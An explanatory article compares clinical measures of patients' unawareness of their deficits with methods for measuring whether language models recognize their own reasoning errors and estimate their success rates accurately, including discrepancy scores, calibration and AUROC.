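# Measuring whether language models can recognize their own reasoning failures

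## Unawareness of deficits in patients and reasoning errors in language models

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time. People use these models to solve mathematical problems, write software and work through arguments, and the models sometimes reason badly. A model may make few errors and still be bad at telling them from its correct work. Neurologists and rehabilitation psychologists have distinguished between patients' deficits and their awareness of those deficits for more than a century. They have found that whether a patient appears to know about a deficit depends on when and how one asks. Comparing a program with an injured brain has limits, but researchers can turn most of these distinctions into tests for language models.

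### Anosognosia and impaired self-awareness

Anosognosia is a patient's unawareness of a deficit caused by brain damage or disease. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the name, from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge", at a meeting in Paris on 11 June 1914. *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia* (Babinski, 1914) describes two women who were paralyzed on the left side (hemiplegia) and did not know it, or seemed not to. One, whose intellect and feelings appeared largely intact, never mentioned the paralysis. When the examiner asked her to move her left arm, she stayed still and silent, "just as if the request concerned someone else", as translated by Azouvi and Peskine in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*. The other woman said, "It is not as if I am paralyzed."

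Von Monakow reported people unaware of their own blindness in 1885, before Babinski described similar patients. In 1914 Babinski wondered whether his patients' ignorance was real or feigned and did not firmly decide, as Viader recounts in *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*. He later concluded that it was real. He also left patients with dementia out of his description, which Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, credit with keeping the new syndrome distinct from a general loss of intellect. The exclusion matters for any later comparison. Anosognosia is interesting because the rest of the mind seems to work, whereas someone who understands very little will naturally fail to understand their own condition too.

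The unawareness can be selective. One of Babinski's early patients complained of an old phlebitis (an inflamed vein) but was unaware of the paralysis. Azouvi and Peskine report that other patients admit that a leg is weak but not that the arm is, or deny weakness while knowing that their speech or sight has suffered. The unawareness also varies in degree. In *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025) describe a four-point scale that Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986. A patient who brings up the paralysis unprompted scores 0, one who mentions it when asked about the strength of the limbs scores 1, one who admits it only after the examiner has demonstrated it scores 2, and one who never admits it scores 3. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* reports that some patients with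 severe unawareness say they have made a movement that did not occur. After a stroke the condition often fades. In one study of 58 patients that Azouvi and Peskine tabulate, 32% had it at three days, 18% at one week and 5% at six months.

Head injuries, tumours and lack of oxygen can also leave a person with poorer memory, planning or reasoning and little awareness of the change. Clinicians usually call this broader condition impaired self-awareness. Estimates of its prevalence vary a good deal between studies. Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026), in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, cite a systematic review of 95 studies that put it at 30–50% of patients with moderate to severe traumatic brain injury. They also report that 76–97% of patients show at least some degree of it early after the injury. *The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale* gives the same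 high range for severe injuries and attributes the spread to the method of measurement.

Patients who do not think they have a problem see little reason to work on it. They take less part in therapy, use fewer compensating strategies and set themselves goals they cannot meet. They live less independently and do worse at returning to work. Their families have to deal with someone who resists help, or who insists on driving or managing money alone. A patient who recovers a skill may not recover insight along with it. Sigala and colleagues describe a trial by Cantor and colleagues of a training programme for 98 people with moderate to severe traumatic injuries, in which planning and related skills improved but self-awareness did not. They also quote clinical guidelines according to which a patient may know about a memory impairment but be unaware of a difficulty with reasoning. A good score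 for awareness in one domain is therefore weak evidence of awareness in another.

### Offline and online awareness

Clinicians distinguish two kinds of awareness that patients can have of their abilities, which *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury* (Terneusen, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) calls offline and online awareness. Offline awareness is what a person says about their abilities when not doing the task, for instance in an interview or on a questionnaire. Online awareness is the person's monitoring of their performance during the task. A man who tells his therapist that his memory is excellent, but mutters "no, that's wrong" each time he misremembers a word from a list, has poor offline awareness and rather good online awareness.

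Crosson, Barco and colleagues (1989), in *Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation*, divided deficits of awareness more finely, into three types, and argued that the type determines which ways of compensating a patient can use. Later writers draw this influential scheme as a pyramid. At the base is intellectual awareness, which means the patient knows that some function is impaired and understands what this implies. Above it is emergent awareness, the recognition of a problem as it occurs. At the top is anticipatory awareness, the recognition before a task that one is likely to have trouble with it. For example, a patient with only intellectual awareness can describe their memory problem but may still leave home without the shopping list. A patient who also has emergent awareness realizes in the shop that the list is at home. A patient with all three expects to forget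 the list and puts it in a pocket before leaving.

In the pyramid, each level needs the one below. Emergent awareness presupposes intellectual awareness, and anticipatory awareness presupposes both.

Toglia and Kirk (2000) rejected this ordering, arguing that a hierarchy does not capture the subtleties of what patients do. They emphasized the difference between knowledge a person has before a task and awareness that the task itself activates. Their Dynamic Comprehensive Model of Awareness has two interacting parts. Stored knowledge about tasks and one's own capabilities is offline and corresponds to intellectual awareness. Online self-monitoring includes both noticing errors and judging the demands of the current task. The model therefore treats anticipatory awareness as online, even if the patient has not yet started, because it is a judgment about the current task rather than about abilities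 in general. A patient's awareness can vary with the familiarity and difficulty of the task and with the feedback available, and either part can fail while the other works.

The two accounts differ on which combinations of awareness can occur. If each of the three kinds of awareness is either present or absent, there are eight possible profiles. The pyramid allows four of them: no awareness, intellectual only, intellectual and emergent, and all three. It rules out, for example, a patient who catches errors as they happen but has no standing knowledge of a deficit, while Toglia and Kirk's account allows such a patient.

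The most common pattern is compatible with both accounts, so it does not help to decide between them. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition*, patients with traumatic brain injury often keep relatively good intellectual awareness but lose much of their emergent and anticipatory awareness. In *Levels of self-awareness after acute brain injury*, Abreu, Seale and colleagues (2001) tested the accounts more directly by comparing 55 patients' self-ratings with clinicians' ratings of their dressing, meal planning and money management. The patients overrated themselves at all three levels, and the researchers found no statistical support for a hierarchy. They added that the field needed new ways to define the levels for measurement, so the null result may be partly due to the instruments.

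O'Keeffe, Dockree and colleagues (2007), in *Awareness of Deficits in Traumatic Brain Injury*, used separate measures for each kind. They tested 31 patients and 31 healthy people, assessing general self-knowledge with an interview and three questionnaires, and emergent awareness with an error-monitoring task. They found that emergent and anticipatory awareness were strongly related, but general self-knowledge correlated with neither. This fits the view that the main division is between offline and online awareness. However, with 31 patients, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant by the usual threshold, so the study could have missed a modest link.

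Bedside observations come closer to showing the profile that the pyramid model rules out. Azouvi and Peskine note that some paralysed patients acknowledge their weakness while the examiner demonstrates it, then deny it again a few minutes later. The Cognitive Awareness Model, a rival clinical account, would attribute the later denial to a failure to store what the patient noticed. A defender of the pyramid model could answer that the examiner did most of the noticing. The evidence still favours Toglia and Kirk, and it gives a practical reason to measure the kinds of awareness separately rather than infer one from another.

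### How a language model reasons, and what it keeps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For problems that need several steps, developers usually have the model write a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that comes before its answer. Each intermediate result, right or wrong, becomes part of the text from which the model computes everything afterwards, much as a person uses the figures already written on a sheet of paper.

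A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. These numbers, called hidden states, are what the model uses to compute its next token. Users never see them, but a researcher with access to the model can record them. The chain of thought need not mention everything that the hidden states contain. Researchers cannot record the activity in a patient's brain as easily, which is one advantage of studying models.

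Models are also worse off than most patients in that they do not learn lasting lessons from their mistakes in ordinary use. Training sets a model's weights, the many stored numbers that govern its calculations, and neither a mistake nor a correction changes them afterward. The model has access to a past failure only through its context, the text it receives as input, which may include the problem, the faulty steps and perhaps a user's complaint. A new conversation starts without that text. Some products save notes from earlier conversations, but the model receives these as text in its context too. Developers may use old failures to train a new version, but this does not change the version that failed.

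### A wrong step, and three ways of recognizing it

A reasoning failure is an invalid step, or a wrong answer resulting from one, in a problem whose solution someone can check. This definition is narrower than common usage. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys failures of intuitive and physically situated reasoning as well as formal logic, and people could disagree about the right answer in many such cases. That disagreement would make it even harder to measure whether models recognize their errors.

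Take a school that buys 17 boxes of 24 pens and hands out 139 of the pens. How many are left? A model might write:

1. 17 × 24 = (17 × 20) + (17 × 4)
2. 17 × 20 = 340
3. 17 × 4 = 58
4. 340 + 58 = 398
5. 398 − 139 = 259

Step 3 is wrong because 17 × 4 is 68, and the correct final answer is 269 pens. Steps 4 and 5 contain wrong numbers, but they are valid because each follows correctly from what precedes it. Step 3 is therefore the only invalid step, and it caused the wrong final answer. If the model had also made an error in step 4 and written 340 + 58 = 408, the two errors would have cancelled and the final answer would have been right. Anyone who graded only the answer would have missed both errors.

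Applied to a model, "awareness" means measurable discrimination or report and implies nothing about experience. Error awareness is the degree to which the model's reports or behaviour distinguish its errors from its correct work. Suppose a model gets step 3 of a five-step solution wrong. If it writes "let me double-check that" after every step, it shows no awareness of the error, because it has treated the wrong step exactly like the other four. If it questions only step 3, it has discriminated, but on a single problem this could be a lucky guess. A researcher therefore has to compare the share of wrong steps the model flags with the share of correct steps it flags over many problems.

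Language model researchers generally discuss these matters as metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of the term for models. Some studies use it for a judgment of competence based on internal representations, and others for little more than revising an answer after feedback. The survey also cites work on both sides of whether models have metacognition at all. Some of that disagreement may well come from measuring different things, which the clinical categories are useful for telling apart.

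For the pen problem, a model would show intellectual awareness if it gave a failure rate close to the true one when asked, before seeing any problem, how reliably it multiplies two-digit numbers without a calculator. But its training data contains many remarks about language models being bad at arithmetic, and it can repeat these whether or not they still hold. Patients also get much of their intellectual awareness from relatives and clinicians, as *The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale* points out. Such second-hand knowledge can count as intellectual awareness, but it has to be accurate for the particular patient or model.

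A model would show emergent awareness in the solution itself if, after writing 58, it went back before answering, wrote that 17 × 4 is 68, and redid the sum. Prompting matters because a user who says "look at step 3 again" has already revealed that something is probably wrong there. A correction at that point resembles a score of 2 on the scale for paralysed patients rather than a 0. In the clinical term, "emergent" means that the patient, or the model, recognizes a problem as it occurs. This is unrelated to the usual meaning in AI research, where an "emergent" ability is one that appears in larger models and is missing from smaller ones.

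A model can show anticipatory awareness before it begins to solve the problem, either by giving itself a lower chance of success than it would on 7 × 8 or by asking for a calculator. The first is evidence from a report and the second is evidence from behaviour. Sigala and colleagues give the example of a patient who says he should not drive but, according to his family, keeps asking for the car keys. A model might likewise say that long multiplication is risky and then do it without using an available calculator.

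There is no obvious reason why the pyramid should apply to language models. A model's general statements about its abilities come from its training or from descriptions of those abilities in its context, whereas its correction of step 3 depends on what it computes from the steps it is given. The same model could correct the multiplication in one conversation and, in the next, generate a statement that it never makes arithmetic mistakes. The pyramid rules out this combination in patients. Detecting it in a model would require comparing the model's statements about its arithmetic with its actual score.

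## Discrepancy scores: claimed ability against actual ability

Clinicians calculate a discrepancy score by subtracting a patient's ability, as rated by someone else or measured by a test, from the patient's own rating of it. This is the most common way to measure impaired self-awareness after a head injury, as Prigatano and Sherer explain in *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases* (2020). Researchers can calculate the same score for a language model, often with a better standard of comparison than a clinician has, but the score is easy to misread in both cases.

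### Three clinical questionnaires

The Patient Competency Rating Scale has 30 items about everyday abilities, such as understanding new instructions, remembering things and controlling one's emotions. Patients rate each item on a five-point scale from "can't do" to "can do with ease", which gives a total between 30 and 150. A relative fills in the same form about the patient, and the clinician subtracts the relative's total from the patient's. A positive result means the patient claims more ability than the relative reports.

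In an invented example, a man who had a severe head injury two years ago rates himself 4 on 18 items and 5 on the other 12, for a total of 132. His wife gives him the same rating on 16 items, one point lower on six, and two points lower on eight, mostly those about memory and temper. Her total is 110, so his discrepancy score is +22.

Early work with the scale suggested that a difference of 9 or 10 points might signal a clinically significant lack of awareness. But a patient and their partner could differ by that much just by reading the words on the scale differently, since it amounts to one step on a third of the items. Researchers later followed patients with severe injuries and persistent unawareness for 20 to 25 years and proposed a cutoff of 20 points. Prigatano and Sherer use "clinically significant" to mean unawareness that leads people to make choices that harm their treatment, relationships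 or work, so it makes sense to base the cutoff on what happens to patients. The cutoff also affects how common the problem seems. In a Spanish sample, 40% of patients rated themselves at least 5 points above their relatives' ratings, whereas a more recent study with the 20-point cutoff found 20%. Differences between the patients may explain some of that gap, because the Spanish sample included people with mild injuries.

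The man in the example is above both cutoffs. If his wife had rated him one step lower than he rated himself on 12 items and agreed with him on the rest, he would have had a significant lack of awareness by the old cutoff but not by the new one. The score does not show why he rates himself so highly, because patients can get the same score for different reasons. Prigatano and Sherer distinguish patients who do not perceive a deficit, and tend to look perplexed when they hear about it, from patients in denial, who partly recognize the problem and get angry or change the subject.

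On the 17 items of the Awareness Questionnaire, patients compare their present abilities with those before the injury, from "much worse" to "much better". Someone who was always forgetful could therefore truthfully report no change and still give himself a low rating for memory on the Patient Competency Rating Scale. According to Prigatano and Sherer, it is not rare for patients to claim to be better than before the injury, and such claims almost always go with severe unawareness.

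For dementia, clinicians use the Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia, described in *Resting-state networks and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (Tondelli, Ballotta and colleagues, 2024). The patient and a carer each answer 30 questions about problems, from 0 (never) to 3 (always), for a total between 0 and 90. A higher total means more problems, so the clinician reverses the subtraction to carer minus patient, and a positive score again suggests unawareness. The cutoffs also differ between studies. Earlier studies classed patients above 32 as unaware, those at 14 or below as aware, and most of those in between as borderline. Tondelli and colleagues counted everyone from 14 upwards as unaware, so a patient who scores 20 can be borderline in one study and unaware in another.

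### When the informant is wrong

These scores treat the relative's or carer's account as the truth. *Executive anosognosia in progressive supranuclear palsy versus Parkinson's disease* (Ye, Seidler and colleagues, 2026) checked such accounts against tests in 38 patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative disease that damages the frontal lobes early, and 27 with Parkinson's disease. The tests covered verbal fluency and sorting cards by rules that change. Patients and informants also filled in a 37-item questionnaire about everyday problems with planning and self-control. Each informant spent at least five hours a week with the patient and had observed them for at least two years.

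The researchers converted all scores to standard deviations from the whole sample's average, then subtracted reported functioning from test performance. A negative result meant that patients did worse on the tests than the reports suggested. In the palsy group, the average was −0.64 using the patients' own reports and −0.51 using their informants' reports. In the Parkinson's group, the averages were +0.94 and +0.79. Informants in both groups erred in the same direction as the patients, and the gap between patients' and informants' ratings did not differ significantly between the diseases. A clinician who compared only the two questionnaires would have missed most of the unawareness that the tests suggested.

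However, the study had no healthy comparison group, so "too few" problems means too few relative to the other patients. Informants in the two groups gave nearly identical ratings on average, but the palsy patients did worse on the tests. This difference alone is enough to make one group's score negative and the other's positive. Ye and colleagues point out that patients may cope well in familiar surroundings despite poor test results, so the informants could be right about daily life. The study is stronger evidence that informants' ratings and test results are not interchangeable than that the informants were mistaken.

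### The score for a language model

A model's discrepancy score in a domain is its claimed success rate minus its measured success rate. If a model's claimed success rate on two-digit multiplication is 90%, and it gets 72 out of 100 problems right, its score is +18 percentage points. Psychologists call a positive score overconfidence.

The claim can be either one statement about the whole domain or the average of separate estimates for each problem. Only the statement about the whole domain measures offline awareness, but most experiments on models use the separate estimates.

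The clinical cutoff of 20 points on the Patient Competency Rating Scale does not apply to language models. It is a sixth of the largest possible difference on that scale and is not equivalent to 20 percentage points. A cutoff for models would need evidence about how large a gap must be before it harms the people who rely on the model.

A researcher can measure the success rate with an answer key, a human grader or another model. An answer key is usually best for problems with short answers, but someone still has to decide what counts as a match. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, but they also tried requiring an exact match. The stricter rule can lower the measured success rate but never raise it, so an overconfident model may look worse even though its answers and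 claims are the same.

Measuring actual ability can require judgment even when a computer checks the proofs. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimate its chance of settling each one. The proof checker Lean verified the resulting proofs, but two answers worked only because the problem statement omitted an intended condition. Three other entries were not clear true-or-false questions, and eight conjectures had already been solved when the model gave its estimates. Excluding these entries changed the result from 13 solved out of 100 to 9 out of 87. The average claim was about 62% in both cases, so the discrepancy only moved from 49 to 51 points. If the discrepancy had been only a few points, the audit could have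 determined whether the model looked overconfident.

Human graders are reliable when the decision is easy. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), research assistants marked guesses about what hand-drawn sketches depicted and agreed on 99.6% of them. Two mathematicians grading a long proof may well agree less often.

A model used as a grader is the closest counterpart to the clinical informant, and it can be wrong in the same direction as the model it grades. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software engineering tasks with automated tests. Before the work began, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex estimated the chance of success at about 70% on average. Another instance of the same model reviewed the finished code and estimated a 73% chance that it was correct. Only 35% of the solutions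 passed the tests. The model's discrepancy is therefore +35 points when measured against the tests, but about −3 when measured against the review by its own copy, which would make it look slightly underconfident. Using another company's model as the grader may not fix this, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT's solutions an average 91% chance of being correct on a subset of 25 tasks.

### How people and chatbots estimated their scores

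Cash and colleagues compared people with several generations of ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later Gemini) and, in the last two of their five studies, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The first two tasks involved predicting future events. Each week for ten weeks, participants picked the winners of American football games and then estimated how many of their picks would be right. The 502 people got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT got 66.4% and estimated 67.1%, while Bard got 56.7% and estimated 65.7%. When picking the winners of nine Academy Awards, 106 people got 3.65 right on average and estimated 4.29. ChatGPT got 5.20 and estimated 5.83, and Gemini got 6.13 and estimated 6.13. The chatbots ran only once a week in the football study and 15 times in the awards study, so their averages are rough.

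In the other three studies, participants did a short practice round with feedback, estimated their score for the main round, did that round without feedback, and estimated their score again. Depending on the study, they named 20 sketches, answered 22 trivia questions, or answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, drawn from data that were not online. The trivia and university questions had two possible answers, so someone guessing would get about 11 and 15 right, respectively. Between 110 and 164 people took part in each study, and each chatbot did the sketches 30 times and the other tasks 100 times.

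| Task | Participant | Actual score | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
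| University (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Most of the gaps are positive, meaning the estimate was higher than the score. The largest is Gemini's on the sketches, where it named fewer than one of the 20 on average but afterwards estimated that it had named more than 14. Sonnet is the main exception, as it underestimated its score before both tasks. People were not clearly better than chatbots at estimating their scores. In 24 comparisons of average error size, chatbots were more accurate in 13, about equal in four and less accurate in seven.

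The paper's results only partly support the university's news article, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, which reported that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. Haiku's errors shrank in both of its studies and Sonnet's did in one, while people's did not shrink on the trivia questions. The results for ChatGPT and Gemini are consistent with the article, as their second estimates were never significantly better than their first. Also, 100 conversations with one chatbot show how consistently it answers, but they are a sample of one model and not comparable to 100 people.

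### Newer models

Models released since then still tend to overestimate themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for forecasts before short tasks, and every model forecast a higher success rate than it achieved. In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 forecast success on about 64% of tasks and achieved 27%, while Gemini 3 Pro forecast 99% and achieved 22%. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which tested models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal, the gap ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2, a large model, to 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

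The 51-point gap on mathematical conjectures dates from August 2026 and involves a very strong model, which solved nine previously open problems. Its forecasts implied about 54 solutions. However, Khaitan and colleagues let the model choose the problems and kept only those to which it gave at least a 50% chance of success. Selecting problems with high forecasts tends to favor forecasts that are too high, so the gap would probably be smaller on conjectures that someone else had chosen.

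On more ordinary questions the gap is much smaller. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on science, reading, logic and other subjects. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. One possible cause of this overconfidence is training on human preferences, which could reward an assured tone if people like it. These figures don't show that the 11 models knew their limits five times better than the model that attempted the conjectures.

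### The same claims can give different gaps

Suppose a model claims 90% accuracy in every domain. Its discrepancy is 30 points where it gets 60% right and 5 points where it gets 85% right. Its self-knowledge is the same in both domains, because it makes the same claim regardless of its ability. At 95% accuracy, it would appear modest, with a score of −5. If its developer improves its arithmetic from 60% to 85%, its discrepancy there will fall by 25 points, which will look like a large gain in self-awareness even though the model still claims 90% everywhere.

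Some real models are almost this rigid. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at exactly 100 on 68% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

Michael and colleagues measured the effect with a task of controllable difficulty. The models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and minimum age, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. For the one-year range, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%, a gap of about +25 points. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%, a gap of about −12. The stated probability therefore rose by 46 points between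 the two ranges, while the true probability rose by 82. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and find it in people too. Any estimate that follows difficulty only loosely will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones, so the effect can be explained without vanity or ignorance. *Blind Spots* found a milder version. All the models lowered their forecasts on a harder set of terminal tasks, but their success rates fell further, and the gaps grew by 2 or 3 points.

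An overconfident model's discrepancy score can fall because the model claims less or because it answers more questions correctly, which complicates comparisons between models. Barkan, Black and Sourbut found that overconfidence tended to fall as Claude models became more capable, but found no such trend among GPT and Llama models. Either change could explain the fall among Claude models. Researchers should therefore report the claimed and measured success rates along with their difference, and compare models on tasks where their success rates are similar. Even then, the score doesn't measure whether a model is less confident in the answers it gets wrong.

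### Errors that cancel

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. A model that claims 90% in algebra and gets 70%, but claims 60% in geometry and gets 80%, has gaps of +20 and −20 and an overall discrepancy of zero if the two sets are the same size. On the dementia questionnaire, 14 of the 60 patients of Tondelli and colleagues averaged 22, and the other 46 averaged −5.6. The average for all 60 was 0.9, close to the score for perfect agreement with their carers.

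To keep overestimates and underestimates from canceling out, Cash and colleagues averaged the absolute difference between each participant's estimate and actual score. Gemini's estimates for the Academy Awards were perfect on average but off by 0.8 categories in a typical run. People's football estimates were only 2 points too low on average, but the average miss was about 16 points.

Even a forecaster with perfect self-knowledge will show some error on this measure, and the shorter the test, the larger that error will be. A forecaster with a true success rate of 66% who always estimates 66% will still miss by about 10 points on average in a week of 15 games, because the score varies by chance. ChatGPT's average error in the football study was 9.4 points, about as small as perfect self-knowledge would produce. On short tests it is therefore better to report both the signed gap and the absolute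 error, and to calculate how large the error would be by chance.

### The wording of the question

The claimed rate depends on the prompt. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing models to look for bugs before estimating whether the code was correct, GPT's gap fell from 39 to 26 points. But its estimates fell by 11 points for code that worked and 12 points for code that failed, so the instruction made it more pessimistic without making it better at telling the two apart. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more for failing code, which may reflect a real improvement, but the differences were not statistically significant.

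Assigning a model a role can have a similar effect. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three older models to answer as an expert, a layperson or another kind of person. The models' stated confidence followed the stereotype, but their accuracy stayed the same. The numerical scale also affects what a confidence rating means. Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60 and found that the models' ratings still clustered near the top. A rating of 95 is 95% of the way up a scale from 0 to 100 but only 87.5% of the way up one from 60 to 100, so a model that habitually writes "95" makes a different claim on each scale.

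Small changes in wording may do less harm. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two similar requests for a confidence rating on 100 questions and found that the ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. The models therefore gave higher ratings to largely the same answers under both wordings, but their average rating could still have shifted, which would change the discrepancy score. If the second wording had lowered every rating by 10 points, the correlation would have been perfect and the discrepancy would still have changed by 10 points. To measure how much of a gap comes from the wording, researchers have to ask the question in several ways and compare the average ratings.

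## Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

Suppose two models each solve 70 of the same 100 problems and state 90% confidence on average. Model A gives 90% every time, while Model B gives 95% on the 70 problems it gets right and about 78% on the 30 it gets wrong. Both have a discrepancy score of +20 points, but only Model B's ratings help a user find the errors. A user who rechecked every answer rated below 90% would catch all 30 of Model B's mistakes. With Model A, they would have to recheck all 100 answers or pick some at random.

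AUROC measures this difference. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Each model has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. Model B's right answer has the higher confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. Model A's pairs are all ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

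Only the order of the ratings affects AUROC. If Model B lowered every rating by 10 points, its discrepancy would halve and its AUROC would stay the same.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual rate of success. For example, a perfectly calibrated model is right on 60% of the answers to which it gives 60% confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of its average confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the reverse case, a participant who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This participant has perfect sensitivity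 but is badly calibrated, because the answers given 99% confidence are all wrong.

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Model A's answers all fall in one bin, so its calibration error is that bin's gap, 20 points. Model B has a gap of 5 points on 70 answers and 78 points on the other 30, which gives a weighted average of 27. Model B therefore has the worse calibration error, even though its ratings are far more useful. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a similar pair of models to argue against choosing between models by calibration error.

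The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and here Model B scores 0.19 against the other model's 0.25. The score depends on both calibration and sensitivity, so a poor result doesn't show which of them is lacking.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score, where lower is better, to test 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Someone who guessed and always gave 25% confidence would score about 0.19, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored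 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

The researchers conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but that model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, tied with Opus to three decimal places. The volunteer better illustrates the difference between accuracy and calibration, with almost the same Brier score as Gemini despite getting 70.5% of the questions right to Gemini's 82.7%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found a clearer difference on 300 questions that models answered in several steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than an open model with 32 billion parameters, but its calibration error was about twice as large, at 0.248 against 0.125.

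Some real models resemble Model A. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) describes three patterns of confidence among 20 leading models, and two of these patterns carry no information about which answers are right. It recommends checking for them before interpreting any other score, much as clinicians check a personality questionnaire for careless or distorted answers. However, a large discrepancy does not imply low sensitivity. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model that overestimated its success on mathematical conjectures by about 50 points still had an AUROC of 0.714, although its ratings were forecasts rather than judgments of finished answers.

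Training can improve how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), researchers trained three small Qwen models on yes-or-no judgments of their own knowledge. Before training, the models' confidence for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Afterward, all three reached an AUROC of about 0.75.

### From a two-choice decision to meta-d′

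AUROC also has a weakness, since it tends to be higher on easier tasks. Psychologists deal with this using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer tells two kinds of things apart.

The first-order task is the decision that the observer will later judge. In one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, a model reads a sentence from which the researchers may have deleted the word "the", and decides whether they did. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model a certain amount of evidence for a deletion. It also assumes that this amount is normally distributed for both intact and altered sentences, with the same standard deviation but a higher average for altered ones. The model answers "deleted" if the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion.

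The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but researchers can calculate d′ from the answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered sentences that the model calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it calls altered. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, and d′ is the hit rate's position minus the false-alarm rate's. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give positions of about +1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. A model that only guesses has a d′ of 0.

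The second-order task is to judge one's own answer. An ideal observer would base its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the criterion, because evidence close to the criterion could easily have come from either kind of sentence. Suppose d′ is 2, the criterion is halfway between the averages, and the observer reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than one standard deviation from the criterion. It will be highly confident in 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones. A stricter or looser rule gives a different pair of percentages. Plotting all the pairs produces a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC, about 0.80 here.

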